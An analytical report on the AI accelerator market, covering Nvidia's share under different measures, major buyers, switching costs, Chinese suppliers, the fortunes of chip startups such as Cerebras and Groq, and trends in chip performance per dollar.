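Estimates of Amazon's Trainium chips show how large the error can be. In January 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, about 1.8 times the figure of just over 1.4 million that Amazon gave a month later. Epoch AI has since published a version of its reasoning, which starts from satellite images and company statements suggesting about a million chips at two large sites that Amazon built for Anthropic. Those sites held perhaps 70 to 85 per cent of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips, and Anthropic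 used perhaps 60 to 90 per cent of all Trainium2 chips. Dividing by both shares gives a central estimate of 1.9 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.3 to 2.7 million. Amazon's figure is near the bottom of that range, probably because Anthropic's share of the chips was higher than outsiders had guessed.

An interval spanning a factor of two is therefore about right for custom chips, while the errors for Nvidia have been much smaller. Epoch AI leaves out several chip families, including Meta's MTIA, Microsoft's Maia, Intel's Gaudi and the chips of startups such as Cerebras. It thinks the omitted families together make up less than 10 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

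### Why Nvidia's market share is 49 per cent, or 90

Published figures for Nvidia's share seem to contradict each other. Tom's Hardware put it at approximately 70 per cent of the accelerator market in May 2026, and Mint put it at roughly 90 per cent in August. *Shipments of high-end cloud AI accelerators, 2027* (2026), by the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES, forecasts 35.1 per cent for 2027, and its growth rates imply 49 per cent for 2026.

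The DIGITIMES numbers cover both GPUs and custom chips, so they can be used to explain most of the disagreement. The 2026 column below is calculated from DIGITIMES's 2027 forecasts and the accompanying growth rates.

| Shipments (millions of chips) | 2026, implied | 2027, forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 7.7 | 9.1 |
| All GPUs | 8.5 | 10.7 |
| Custom chips | 7.2 | 15.3 |
| of which Google | 3.4 | 8.0 |
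| Total | 15.8 | 26.0 |
| Nvidia's share of the total | 49% | 35% |
| Nvidia's share of GPUs | 90% | 85% |

Nvidia ships about half of all high-end accelerators and 90 per cent of the GPUs. Mint does not define its 90 per cent figure, but the figure is consistent with a count that excludes the chips that Google, Amazon and others make for themselves.

The 70 per cent figure may be a share of servers. The same Tom's Hardware article cites a projection that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8 per cent of AI server shipments in 2026, which leaves about 72 per cent for GPU servers of all brands. Servers are a poor unit of comparison because some hold eight accelerators and Nvidia's current rack-sized systems hold 72. The forecasters behind the numbers also disagree about how fast custom chips are growing.

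Market shares measured in money can differ from shares measured in chips or computing power. Suppose Nvidia sells a million GB200 chips, a version of Blackwell, while Google takes delivery of a million seventh-generation TPUs for its own data centres. The chips have similar peak 8-bit speeds, about 5,000 trillion operations a second for the GB200 and 4,614 trillion for the TPU. But Epoch AI puts the price of a GB200 at $33,000 to $42,000, with a midpoint of $37,500, and that of the TPU at $12,000.

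| What is counted | Nvidia's share |
|---|---|
| Chips sold on the open market | 100% |
| Money the buyers paid | 76% |
| Cost of production | 56% |
| Peak computing power | 52% |
| Number of chips | 50% |

The chips in this example are nearly equal in speed and fairly similar in production cost. Nvidia's share of the spending is much higher because its profit margin is much higher. Across Epoch AI's price ranges, that share would be between 69 and 81 per cent.

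Nvidia accounted for roughly 87 per cent of combined accelerator sales and spending on in-house chips in the first three quarters of its fiscal year 2026, from February to October 2025. Its computing revenue was $111 billion. Over about the same months, AMD earned perhaps $4.6 billion from Instinct. Google's TPUs cost about $9.4 billion, if its spending was even through the year, and Amazon's Trainium2 chips cost about $3.1 billion, at SemiAnalysis's estimate of $4,000 each. Nvidia's true share was a little lower, because these figures leave out Chinese suppliers and smaller custom programmes.

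A high share of revenue is therefore weak evidence of who has the computing power. According to Epoch AI, Google held more computing power than any other company at the end of 2025, mostly in TPUs that had never been on sale. The share of chips available to outside buyers is the most relevant measure of whether customers have a choice, and by that measure Nvidia is close to a monopoly. The share of computing power is a better guide to who can train and run large models.

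### The buyers

Most of the demand comes from a few companies. In its work on who owns AI chips, Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025, Meta for 13 per cent, Amazon and Google for about 9 per cent each, and Oracle for 7 or 8 per cent. Neither Nvidia nor its customers publish these shares, so Epoch AI started with analysts' estimates, mostly from 2024, and adjusted them to fit what Nvidia has said about its largest customers as a group and what the buyers spent on equipment.

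Four of these five companies also have their own accelerators. Meta has deployed hundreds of thousands of its MTIA chips, yet in February 2026 it agreed to buy millions more chips from Nvidia. Google had ordered 400,000 GB200s by August 2024, and one industry analyst thinks it buys Nvidia GPUs in quantity partly because it cannot get enough TPUs. Cloud companies also need Nvidia's chips because many of their tenants ask for them. Jassy said on Amazon's October 2026 earnings call that the company installs an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds, according to *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026). At that pace, it would install about 2.25 million a year.

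AMD depends on an even smaller group of buyers. Meta and Microsoft took most of its AI GPUs in 2024. The first users of Helios, its new rack-sized system, are Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. Hargreaves Lansdown's *AMD (Q3 Results)* notes that AMD has given some of its biggest customers the right to receive AMD shares as part of their deals. This is in effect a discount that isn't reflected in the chips' price, so AMD's revenue somewhat overstates what buyers would pay for its GPUs without the shares.

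### Whether a buyer can switch

Anthropic is the best example of a developer that can choose among suppliers. By October 2025 it had roughly 500,000 Trainium2 chips running at Amazon's site in Indiana, and that month it committed to using up to a million of Google's TPUs. In November NVIDIA (2025) announced that Anthropic would also adopt its systems, starting with 1 gigawatt of capacity (the industry often measures data centres by the electricity they draw). A year later Anthropic was also using AMD's racks.

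OpenAI is also using several chip designers, though more of its plans have yet to be carried out. It has agreements for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems, 10 gigawatts of its own chips designed with Broadcom, and 2 gigawatts of Trainium, plus a deal with Cerebras. It already uses AMD's racks, and Microsoft has run OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models on its Maia 200 chip. A developer can therefore run a leading model on hardware from competing designers.

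Google has also begun to let customers use TPUs outside its own cloud, which Mint notes is closer to how Nvidia sells its chips. Customers can still only rent Amazon's Trainium through AWS, but Jassy said in October 2026 that Amazon intends to offer it outside AWS by the end of 2027.

The main obstacle to switching from Nvidia is software. Most AI programmers work in a framework such as PyTorch, which passes each step of a model to a ready-made routine for the chip. Moving a standard model to another chip may therefore take little work. But developers who want high utilisation write their own routines for the slowest steps and fit them to the memory sizes and timing of a particular chip. Most of these routines and their debugging tools were written for Nvidia's CUDA software. A company that leaves Nvidia has to rewrite its custom routines, check that the model still gives the same results,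 and get thousands of unfamiliar chips to work together without crashing.

Most of this cost is the same for a thousand chips as for a million. Suppose, for illustration, that the move takes $50 million of engineers' time and saves $10,000 per chip. It would pay for itself at 5,000 chips. A developer with a million chips would spend only $50 per chip on the move, but a company with 500 would spend $100,000 per chip, which is more than the price of the chip.

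The pattern of sales fits this explanation. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis report that Anthropic was the only large outside user of Trainium2. AMD sells to a few very large customers, while Nvidia's sales to smaller clouds and enterprises have almost tripled in a year. That growth is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the smaller clouds rent their chips to large developers.

Small customers can avoid rewriting CUDA code by buying model output instead of chips. Amazon says more than 125,000 customers use Bedrock, its service for running AI models, and that most of the work runs on Trainium. A business that sends text to Bedrock and gets text back has no code to rewrite because Amazon and the model's developer have already done that for all customers. The cost of leaving CUDA falls mainly on companies that train or heavily modify their own models but are too small to spread the cost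 over many chips.

While every supplier sells all it can make, we can't tell how much of Nvidia's profit margin is due to customers being locked in to CUDA and how much to scarcity. Its gross margin was 74.8 per cent in the latest quarter, and Mint puts that of its nearest rivals about 20 percentage points lower. Mint also reported in August that Nvidia had told some of its biggest customers to expect server prices to rise by more than 15 per cent in many cases. A seller would normally find it hard to raise prices this much if its customers could leave easily. In a shortage, however, even a seller with good competitors can do so, because they have nothing left to sell. Amazon says that Trainium2 is largely sold out and Trainium3 nearly so.

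Rival chips appear to be cheaper for those who can use them. Amazon claims 30 per cent better price-performance for Trainium2 than for comparable GPUs, and Google puts the total cost of a seventh-generation TPU at 44 per cent below that of a GB200 server. Both figures come from the sellers, and Google's is based on the price it pays Broadcom for a TPU rather than the price it charges outside customers.

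Having more chip designers to choose from gives buyers some protection against high prices and one designer's mistakes, but almost none against an interruption at TSMC, which makes the chips of all five hyperscalers, Broadcom, Nvidia and AMD. An earthquake or a blockade of Taiwan would stop nearly all of these suppliers at once. Even in normal times, if TSMC's production lines are fully booked, AMD cannot order more chips to take customers from Nvidia. The business of helping other companies develop custom chips is also concentrated, with Broadcom and Marvell together holding roughly 95 per cent of it.

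### China

China is the main exception to the dependence on TSMC, largely because of American export controls. The United States restricts which accelerators companies may sell there. Nvidia first responded with slower versions of its chips, the A800 and H800, which the government banned in October 2023. Nvidia then sold the H20, a much weaker Hopper chip, from February 2024 until another ban in April 2025. While such sales were legal, they made up around 15 per cent of Nvidia's total. The same rules cost AMD $800 million in one quarter of 2025.

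In late 2025 Nvidia got permission to export the H200, a better chip than the H20. But its revenue forecast for the quarter to January 2027, about $130 billion, still assumes no sales of data-centre computing products to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Those sales may not have stopped, but Nvidia would have included them if it expected them to be large.

Huawei is the largest Chinese supplier. Epoch AI's best estimate is that it shipped about 450,000 of its Ascend accelerators in 2024 and 800,000 in 2025, as it shifted towards a much faster model. The US Commerce Department's estimate for 2025 was far lower, at 200,000, perhaps because it counted only chips made entirely in China. Huawei had obtained processor silicon from TSMC and imported its high-bandwidth memory until the US government tightened export controls.

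Cambricon, which grew out of the DianNao research, is much smaller but publishes better figures, because as a listed company it discloses its production and sales in an annual report. Epoch AI calculates from these disclosures that Cambricon sold about 25,000 of its Siyuan 590 accelerators in 2024 and 110,000 in 2025. A single customer, probably ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, accounted for 79 per cent of its revenue in 2024. In 2025, four new large buyers joined and the average price rose by 26 per cent, to about $8,500. The ban on the H20 is the obvious explanation, since it removed the strongest competing product just as demand was growing.

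Prices are the clearest sign that China is a partly separate market. Epoch AI rates Cambricon's Siyuan 590 at 0.26 of an H100 in peak speed, so at $8,500 per chip it costs about $33,000 per H100-equivalent. Nvidia's GB200 costs $37,500 and provides about 2.5 H100-equivalents, or $15,000 per H100-equivalent. Published speeds for the Siyuan 590 vary, so the 0.26 figure is approximate, but a price gap this large could not last if Chinese companies were free to buy Nvidia's best chips. The markets are not fully separate because smugglers bring some chips into China, though Epoch AI does not model how many.

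Chinese designers still supply a small share of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2025 shipments at 530,000 H100-equivalents, and Cambricon's come to about 30,000 by Epoch AI's rating. Together they made up at most 5 or 6 per cent of the total sold that year by all the suppliers Epoch AI counts, which was more than 10 million. China's share of new capacity was larger, since Nvidia was still selling it H20s in the first months of the year. In a comparison from November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, built with Ascend chips, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

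Output is growing fast from this low level. Cambricon is targeting 500,000 accelerators for 2026, more than four times what it sold in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Epoch AI. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes Cambricon's Siyuan 590 with a process roughly equal to TSMC's 7-nanometre generation. TSMC makes the newest TPUs, Trainium and Maia chips with its 3-nanometre process.

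## Company histories: what became of the chip startups

A startup that designs AI accelerators needs years and a lot of outside funding before it has anything to sell. The fifth test of a market is whether such companies come and go in the ordinary way, by listing their shares, finding a buyer or going bankrupt. Chip startups have done all three since 2016, but some of their funding came from their own customers, and the most expensive exit was a deal with Nvidia.

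### Cerebras and the undivided wafer

Cerebras, a California company incorporated in 2016, decided to make each chip from a whole silicon wafer. Chip factories usually print many copies of a design on a wafer and then cut them apart. Data moves much faster within a chip than between chips, so wiring the pieces together again slows computation and uses more electricity.

Earlier attempts to sell a chip the size of a whole wafer had all failed, in large part because of flaws in the silicon. Suppose, for illustration, that a factory leaves one flaw in every 10 square centimetres. A chip of 8.4 square centimetres, about the largest anyone made before Cerebras, has a 43 per cent chance of being perfect. A chip of 462 square centimetres, the size Cerebras wanted, would have about 46 flaws, so the factory would never produce a perfect one. Cerebras therefore built its chip from a huge number of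 small cores, including spares, so the chip can shut down a flawed core and route data around it. Its engineers also had to connect the separately printed areas of the wafer, and find ways to power and cool a chip the size of a dinner plate without cracking it.

Cerebras's share-offering prospectus (2026) lists 900,000 cores and 44 gigabytes of memory on its third-generation chip, the WSE-3. The cores can read that memory at 21 quadrillion bytes a second, 2,625 times the memory bandwidth of Nvidia's B200. Memory bandwidth matters most for chatbots, because a chip that produces one token at a time spends nearly all its time fetching the model's weights.

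Cerebras claims that its service answers up to 15 times as fast as the leading GPU-based ones. That is far less than its 2,625-fold advantage in memory bandwidth, partly because GPU operators spread a model over several chips that read their memory at the same time, and partly because other delays limit speed once fetching weights is no longer the slowest step. The 15-fold figure is a best case on openly available models, and it measures response time, not the cost per token.

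Cerebras cites Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models and services, to support its claim to be fastest. Outsiders can check this kind of claim fairly easily, because anyone with an account can time the answers. Cerebras also claims that many customers trained models more than 10 times as fast as on GPUs of the same generation. That is harder to check because the evidence is what Cerebras reports about its customers.

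### Who paid for Cerebras

The first systems, delivered in 2020, sold poorly outside supercomputing and the life sciences. The founders write that the market wasn't ready and that GPUs were not yet the bottleneck. Sales rose sharply after ChatGPT's release.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue ($ million) | 24.6 | 78.7 | 290.3 | 510.0 |
| Gross margin | 12% | 33% | 42% | 39% |

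Most of this money came from Abu Dhabi. Cerebras first filed to list its shares in September 2024, when the technology group G42 was both its main customer and an investor. A US national-security review of G42's stake held up the listing. Cerebras withdrew the filing in October 2025 and filed publicly again in April 2026.

By then the company was still about as dependent on customers in Abu Dhabi. G42's share of revenue had fallen from 85 per cent in 2024 to 24 per cent in 2025, but the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, also in Abu Dhabi, accounted for another 62 per cent. The two are related parties under accounting rules. All other customers together paid about $71 million in 2025, compared with at most $44 million the year before. That is decent growth, but the base was small for a company that had been selling computers for six years.

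Cerebras reported net income of $237.8 million for 2025, while Bloomberg's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Systems Files Publicly for US IPO* (2026) gave $87.9 million, the part belonging to common shareholders. Both figures include a non-cash gain of $363 million on a financial contract, so neither reflects the business itself. The company's operations lost $145.9 million, more than in 2024.

Cerebras's prospects changed in December 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from it for delivery between 2026 and 2028, with an option on 1,250 megawatts more by the end of 2030. Cerebras's prospectus values the contract at more than $20 billion, and its later accounts fit that figure, although some reports said over $10 billion. On 30 September 2026 the company had $26.1 billion of contracted sales still to deliver, mostly from OpenAI, according to CNA's *Cerebras shares jump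 17% on upbeat annual forecast, easing AI jitters* (2026).

OpenAI also lent Cerebras about $1 billion at 6 per cent, and waives the interest on whatever Cerebras repays in computing capacity or hardware. It also received the right to buy 33.4 million shares for almost nothing. Those shares would be worth $6.2 billion at the offering price, but OpenAI gets all of them only if it buys the full 2,000 megawatts and Cerebras meets certain targets. If the optional capacity costs as much per megawatt as the rest, the shares amount to a discount of roughly 12 per cent, similar in kind to the one AMD gives its largest customers. In return, Cerebras may not sell certain products to named competitors of OpenAI, and OpenAI may cancel some or all of the contract if deliveries are late.

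Cerebras listed on the Nasdaq exchange on 14 May 2026 at $185 a share, which valued it at about $40 billion. It raised $6.4 billion, including the proceeds from extra shares sold to meet demand. In its first-quarter results, Cerebras (2026) called this the largest semiconductor listing of all time. Ordinary investors were now willing to put a lot of money into a competitor of Nvidia, but by mid-November the shares had lost about 47 per cent. CNA measures that fall from the offering price, while UA.News' *Cerebras shares rise 13% after quarterly report and Microsoft deal* (2026) measures it from the first day of trading.

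Cerebras's revenue kept growing, reaching $584 million in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. That total combines first- and third-quarter figures from the company's results with the $180.1 million given for the second quarter in Sacra's company profile, *Cerebras Systems*. Revenue also shifted from hardware to cloud services. Third-quarter cloud revenue more than tripled from a year earlier to $141.9 million, while hardware sales fell from $96.8 million to $68.9 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Rallies 13% After-Hours* (2026).

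Cerebras reported revenue of $210.8 million for that quarter and a loss of 67 cents a share. It prefers to quote adjusted figures, which show revenue of $230.9 million and a small profit. The difference in revenue probably comes mostly from share rights like OpenAI's, whose value Cerebras has to deduct from reported sales. Even the adjusted revenue is about one five-hundredth of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue.

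Microsoft has signed up as a Cerebras customer, Oracle plans to offer Cerebras's service in 2027, and Amazon has agreed to put Cerebras systems in its own data centres. The company's main problem now is supplying enough capacity. It has contracted 700 megawatts of data-centre power for the end of 2027, less than it has promised OpenAI alone by 2028. Its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said in November that it lacked the capacity for a broad launch of a faster service tier that OpenAI had previewed in August.

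### Groq's deal with Nvidia

Jonathan Ross, who had worked on Google's TPU, founded Groq in 2016. Groq also put fast memory on the chip, but used many small chips instead of one huge one. Its software fixes the timing of every operation before a program starts. The company promised very fast answers from language models and sold access to the models through a public cloud service, so developers could measure the speed themselves.

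A model has to fit into this fast memory, and there isn't much of it. The table compares the designs for a model with 70 billion two-byte weights, excluding the memory used by conversations. The LP30 is the version of Groq's chip that Nvidia now sells.

| Chip | Memory for weights | Time to read all of it once | Chips needed to hold the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 GB (HBM) | 24 milliseconds | 2 |
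| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB (on chip) | 2 microseconds | 4 |
| Groq LP30 | 0.5 GB (on chip) | 3 microseconds | 280 |

Leading models are much larger than this. *Cloud growth to power two-thirds of Cerebras revenue in 2026* (Kansal, 2026), an analyst's note, describes the open question about Cerebras as whether its design can stay efficient as models grow, and the same doubt applies more strongly to Groq's smaller chips.

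In December 2025, three months after investors had valued Groq at $6.9 billion, Nvidia agreed to pay $17 billion for a non-exclusive licence to its designs and hired Ross and much of the engineering team. Nvidia did not take over any shares, products or customer contracts, so the deal was not formally an acquisition. Tom's Hardware's *Former Groq engineers sue board over $20 billion Nvidia deal* gives the breakdown from Nvidia's annual report: $2.5 billion for the technology itself and $14.4 billion for goodwill, which Nvidia attributes mainly to the workforce and the future development of the technology.

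The deal is better evidence that Groq's design works than any benchmark Groq published, because Nvidia could test the claims thoroughly and then paid more than twice Groq's recent valuation. Nvidia also put the chips into production in a rack called LPX, which holds 256 of them and works alongside its Vera Rubin system. But a dominant company may pay a high price to keep a competitor from growing, and outsiders can't tell how much of the $17 billion was for that. The US Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia tried to avoid antitrust scrutiny, according to two unnamed people cited in a New York Times story that CNA relayed in *DOJ probes Nvidia's licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports*.

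Two former engineers are suing Groq's previous board. They allege that it transferred staff and technology to Nvidia in a way that kept billions of dollars from other shareholders. They value the deal at $20 billion, including a $3 billion pool of Nvidia shares for engineers who moved. Groq calls the suit meritless. The remaining company no longer designs chips and rents out computing from 13 data centres. Investors valued it at $3.5 billion in August 2026. It plans to buy Nvidia's LPX racks, which use technology Groq invented.

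Groq was a success under the fifth test because its backers found a buyer at a high price. The deal left anyone who wanted an alternative to Nvidia with one fewer independent chip designer.

### Companies that sold cheaply or failed

Graphcore, a British company founded in 2016, took much the same approach to memory as Groq and Cerebras. Its second-generation chip spread 0.9 gigabytes of memory among about 1,500 cores, and the company promised that the chip would train and run new kinds of network much better than a GPU. The chips worked and went on sale. Investors put in about $700 million and valued the company at $2.8 billion in 2020. Yet in 2022 its revenue was only $2.7 million and its pre-tax loss was about $205 million. SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, bought Graphcore in July 2024 for an undisclosed sum. The press reported a price of around $600 million, which is less than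 investors had put in.

Intel bought two startups, Nervana and Habana Labs, and got little from either. In December 2019 it paid about $2 billion for Habana, an Israeli company that had already built its Gaudi accelerators, and a month later it gave up on Nervana's training chips. Amazon rented out Gaudi chips in its cloud, and Intel published standard benchmark results for them, so there was little doubt that the hardware worked. But Intel missed its target of $500 million in Gaudi sales for 2024. Pat Gelsinger, its chief executive at the time, blamed the change between chip generations and the difficulty of the software.

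Wave Computing promoted a dataflow processor, in which each operation runs as soon as its inputs arrive. In 2018 it bought MIPS, an old processor-design business. It filed for bankruptcy in April 2020, before its accelerator had gained a significant market. The company emerged from bankruptcy a year later, took the name MIPS and stopped working on AI training.

SambaNova, founded in 2017 by two Stanford professors and an experienced chip executive, also built dataflow processors. Investors valued it at more than $5 billion in 2021. It delivered complete systems, including some to US national laboratories. In 2025 it cut about 15 per cent of its staff and shifted from training to inference. Late that year, Intel was reportedly in talks to buy it for about $1.6 billion.

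Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, set up a testbed where outside researchers could run their own programs on systems from Cerebras, Graphcore, Groq, SambaNova and Habana. Such tests can show that a chip performs as its designers promised. Graphcore's and Habana's chips did, but the companies still sold very few of them.

### Newer products and plans

Four younger or still independent startups are taking different approaches to the same market opportunity. The table describes them as of the start of 2026.

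| Company | Promise | Delivered | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-Matrix (US) | Fast inference by doing arithmetic inside the memory | A card called Corsair, launched in late 2024 | Little; the published speeds are its own |
| FuriosaAI (South Korea) | Inference with less electricity | A card called RNGD | LG's AI laboratory reported 2.25 times the performance per watt of its GPUs |
| Etched (US) | A chip that runs only transformers, 20 times as fast as an H100 | A design and large funding rounds | None published |
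| Tenstorrent (US and Canada) | Cheaper programmable cards with open-source software | Cards that anyone can order | Outside developers run them and share their code |

FuriosaAI has the best evidence of the four, because LG tested its card for months before adopting it. But LG is a single customer, and it compared the card with a GPU of its choice, using its own models.

Investors have funded chip startups without waiting for such evidence. Etched raised $120 million in 2024 on the strength of its design, and d-Matrix reached a valuation of $2 billion a year later. FuriosaAI turned down an offer of about $800 million from Meta in 2025 to stay independent. New accelerator companies can raise money, as the fifth test requires, but the amounts reflect investors' hopes for the chips.

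### Startup chips in research papers

Mentions in research papers give a rough idea of who uses these chips. Air Street Capital, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, counts these mentions each year. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) projects 49,339 mentions of accelerators for the whole of 2026, based on counts up to 1 June. Nvidia accounts for 44,715 of the projected mentions, or 91 per cent.

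| Chip designer | Mentions in 2026 (projected) |
|---|---|
| Groq | 264 |
| Cerebras | 242 |
| SambaNova | 52 |
| Graphcore | 40 |
| Cambricon | 33 |
| Habana | 24 |

Together these six make up 1.3 per cent of the total. AMD has 472 mentions and Apple has 998, so researchers use ordinary Macs more often than the chips of all six companies combined. Groq's count rose by 49 per cent in a year and Cerebras's by 8 per cent, while Graphcore's and Habana's fell.

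Even these small numbers overstate independent use because, as Air Street Press notes, papers about startup chips often have authors from the company that makes them. The counts also miss some use, since many researchers use a model through a cloud service and never mention the chip behind it, and the largest AI developers publish less and less of their best work. Paper counts therefore reflect academic habits much more than sales. Mentions of Google's TPUs fell by 7 per cent although Google has more computing power than any other company, and Cambricon has only 33 mentions despite its large sales in China.

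### How far the cases can be trusted

The companies described here all raised enough money to become known. A startup that runs out of money before finishing its first chip leaves almost no trace, so these histories can't show how often chip startups fail. The Lincoln surveys are a better guide because they show which companies dropped out between editions, but they also include large companies like Google, and a company can drop off the list without going out of business.

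Private companies also choose which numbers to publish. We know how little Graphcore sold because British law makes private companies file accounts. We know how much Cerebras depended on G42 because American law required it to disclose this before selling shares to the public. For SambaNova, Etched or d-Matrix, outsiders mostly have to rely on funding rounds. The valuation from a funding round is the price per share paid by the newest investors, multiplied by the total number of shares, even though those investors often have the right to get their money back before other shareholders do.

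A handful of cases is too few to show why one company did better than another. Graphcore, Groq and Cerebras all relied on memory inside the chip. Graphcore may have failed because of its software, because its chips were too small for large language models, or because it ran short of money before demand for fast inference grew, and all three explanations fit the facts.

### The turn to fast inference

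The startups that lasted ended up in the inference business. Cerebras began with training and launched its inference cloud in August 2024. SambaNova also moved from training to inference, as Groq had done earlier. d-Matrix, FuriosaAI and Etched designed their chips for inference from the start.

Cerebras sells tokens through the cloud, so its customers do not have to move their own programs off CUDA. Amazon's customers avoid the same work by using Bedrock, whereas Graphcore and Habana mostly asked customers to move their programs themselves. But a chip company that sells tokens also has to become a data-centre operator. Cerebras warns investors that it signs long leases for its buildings while many of its cloud customers commit for much shorter periods, so a fall in demand would leave it paying for idle space.

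Partly because of that need for capital, these companies depend on a few very large customers. G42 and the university in Abu Dhabi paid Cerebras in advance, and OpenAI lent it money, which helped it build systems before it could bill for them. Groq had a $1.5 billion commitment from Saudi Arabia in 2025. A single cancelled order could seriously damage a company financed this way.

Manufacturing creates a similar weakness. Cerebras depends on TSMC for its wafers, generally has no long-term guarantee of capacity, and buys some components from a single supplier. Groq chose Samsung to manufacture its newer chip. But both companies put memory on the chip itself, so they don't have to compete for HBM, which nearly all large accelerators need. Feldman told CNBC that long delivery times and higher prices for GPUs were helping his hardware sales, according to UA.News. Some of the current demand for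 startup chips may therefore come from the shortage of Nvidia's, and could shrink when that shortage ends.

Fast inference has also led companies to pair the startups' chips with GPUs. GPUs are well suited to reading a prompt, because the model can process all its tokens together, while chips with on-chip memory are well suited to writing the answer one token at a time. In July 2026 Cerebras announced that it would combine its chip with AMD's Helios systems, and Cerebras's cloud now uses AMD's GPUs to process prompts. Nvidia divides the work in the same way between its own GPUs and the chips it licensed from Groq.

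## Specifications and benchmarks: how fast accelerators have improved

The fourth test of a market is whether anyone other than the sellers, here Nvidia and the startups, measures performance. Independent measurements exist for some recent chips, but not all. The long-run trend has to be drawn from the sellers' data sheets, because nobody has run the same program on every chip released since 2007.

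### Growth rates from data sheets

Epoch AI estimated in October 2024 that accelerators' peak 16-bit speed had grown by 36 per cent a year, as Heffernan reports in *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. Older research found that speed per dollar grew about as fast, doubling every 2.1 years for machine-learning GPUs and every 2.5 years for GPUs in general, according to ALLPCB, a supplier of circuit boards.

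*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found much faster growth. It fitted an exponential curve to each measure in the specifications of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released between 2007 and 2025. Peak 16-bit speed grew by 62 per cent a year and launch prices by 15 per cent, so speed per dollar grew by 41 per cent a year.

In August 2026 Epoch AI published a new estimate based on chip sales. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divided the total peak speed of the chips sold by the amount spent on them, adjusted for inflation. The estimate covered 24 models from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and Cambricon. Peak speed per unit of spending grew by 49 per cent a year, with a 90 per cent interval from 36 to 66 per cent.

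| Estimate | Chips | Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Accelerators from many makers | 16-bit speed | 36% | 2.3 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | 102 Nvidia GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit speed | 62% | 1.4 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same | 16-bit speed per dollar | 41% | 2.0 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same | Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.4 |
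| Del Sozzo and colleagues | The same | Memory bandwidth per dollar | 8% | 9.2 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 models sold 2023–2025 | Speed per dollar, adjusted for precision | 49% | 1.7 |

Del Sozzo and colleagues think the slower estimates come from two mistakes. Other researchers gave a lot of weight to devices that hardly anyone uses for AI, such as desktop cards, and analysed matrix units (the circuits Nvidia calls tensor cores) separately from ordinary arithmetic. Del Sozzo and colleagues say these mistakes lower the estimated growth rate by 26 to 37 percentage points. Epoch AI's estimate of 36 per cent is 26 points below theirs.

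But one of the researchers' own choices raises the measured rate. Nvidia's GPUs had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so the researchers used 32-bit speeds for those older chips, and their trend includes the gain from switching to 16 bits. Including that gain is fair to people training networks, who did get faster arithmetic, but it can happen only once. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) avoids the problem by plotting Epoch AI's data at 32 bits throughout, though according to its notes this may understate the speed of modern training.

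The 49 per cent figure has a different weakness, which is that 12 quarters with one big change of generation are a thin basis for a long-run trend. Speed per dollar grew by only 6 per cent a year until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over from the Hopper generation. The calculation also uses the prices Google and Amazon pay their manufacturing partners for TPUs and Trainium. At those prices, a dollar spent on a sixth-generation TPU buys 2.5 times as much peak speed as a dollar spent on a GB300, the best Nvidia chip in the data, partly because Nvidia's price includes a much larger profit.

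### Half the bits, twice the speed

The H100 can do 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or about 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. The rate doubles because wires and registers that carry sixteen 16-bit numbers can carry thirty-two 8-bit ones, and because multipliers for shorter numbers are smaller, so designers can fit at least two 8-bit multipliers in the space of one 16-bit multiplier.

The table compares the H100, from 2022, with Nvidia's B300, from 2025. The last column multiplies speed by the number of bits.

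| Chip and format | Trillion operations a second | Times bits |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 989 | 15,800 |
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 15,800 |
| B300, 8-bit | 4,500 | 36,000 |
| B300, 4-bit | 14,000 | 56,000 |

When both chips use 8-bit numbers, the B300 is 2.3 times as fast as the H100. The B300 contains two large pieces of silicon where the H100 has one, so each piece is only 1.14 times as fast as an H100. A seller can claim a 14-fold improvement in three years by comparing the first and last rows of the table, which use different number formats.

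Del Sozzo and colleagues make the same complaint about "Huang's law", a claim about the pace of GPU progress named after Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The law compares older chips at 16 bits with newer ones at 4, and its growth rate is nearly double the one Del Sozzo and colleagues found.

Epoch AI's 2026 estimate uses the product in the last column to avoid this. The correction works perfectly for the H100 but not for the B300, because Nvidia added 4-bit circuits that made the chip more than three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8. Epoch AI rates the GB300, which is the B300 sold with an ordinary processor, at 2.33 times the H100's performance per dollar. That rating seems to be based on the 4-bit speed, which implies a price of $39,000. This is more plausible than the roughly $25,000 implied by the 8-bit speed, which is far less than the older GB200 costs. A buyer whose model needs 8-bit numbers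 would therefore gain much less from the newest chips than the 49 per cent trend suggests.

### Taking the gains apart

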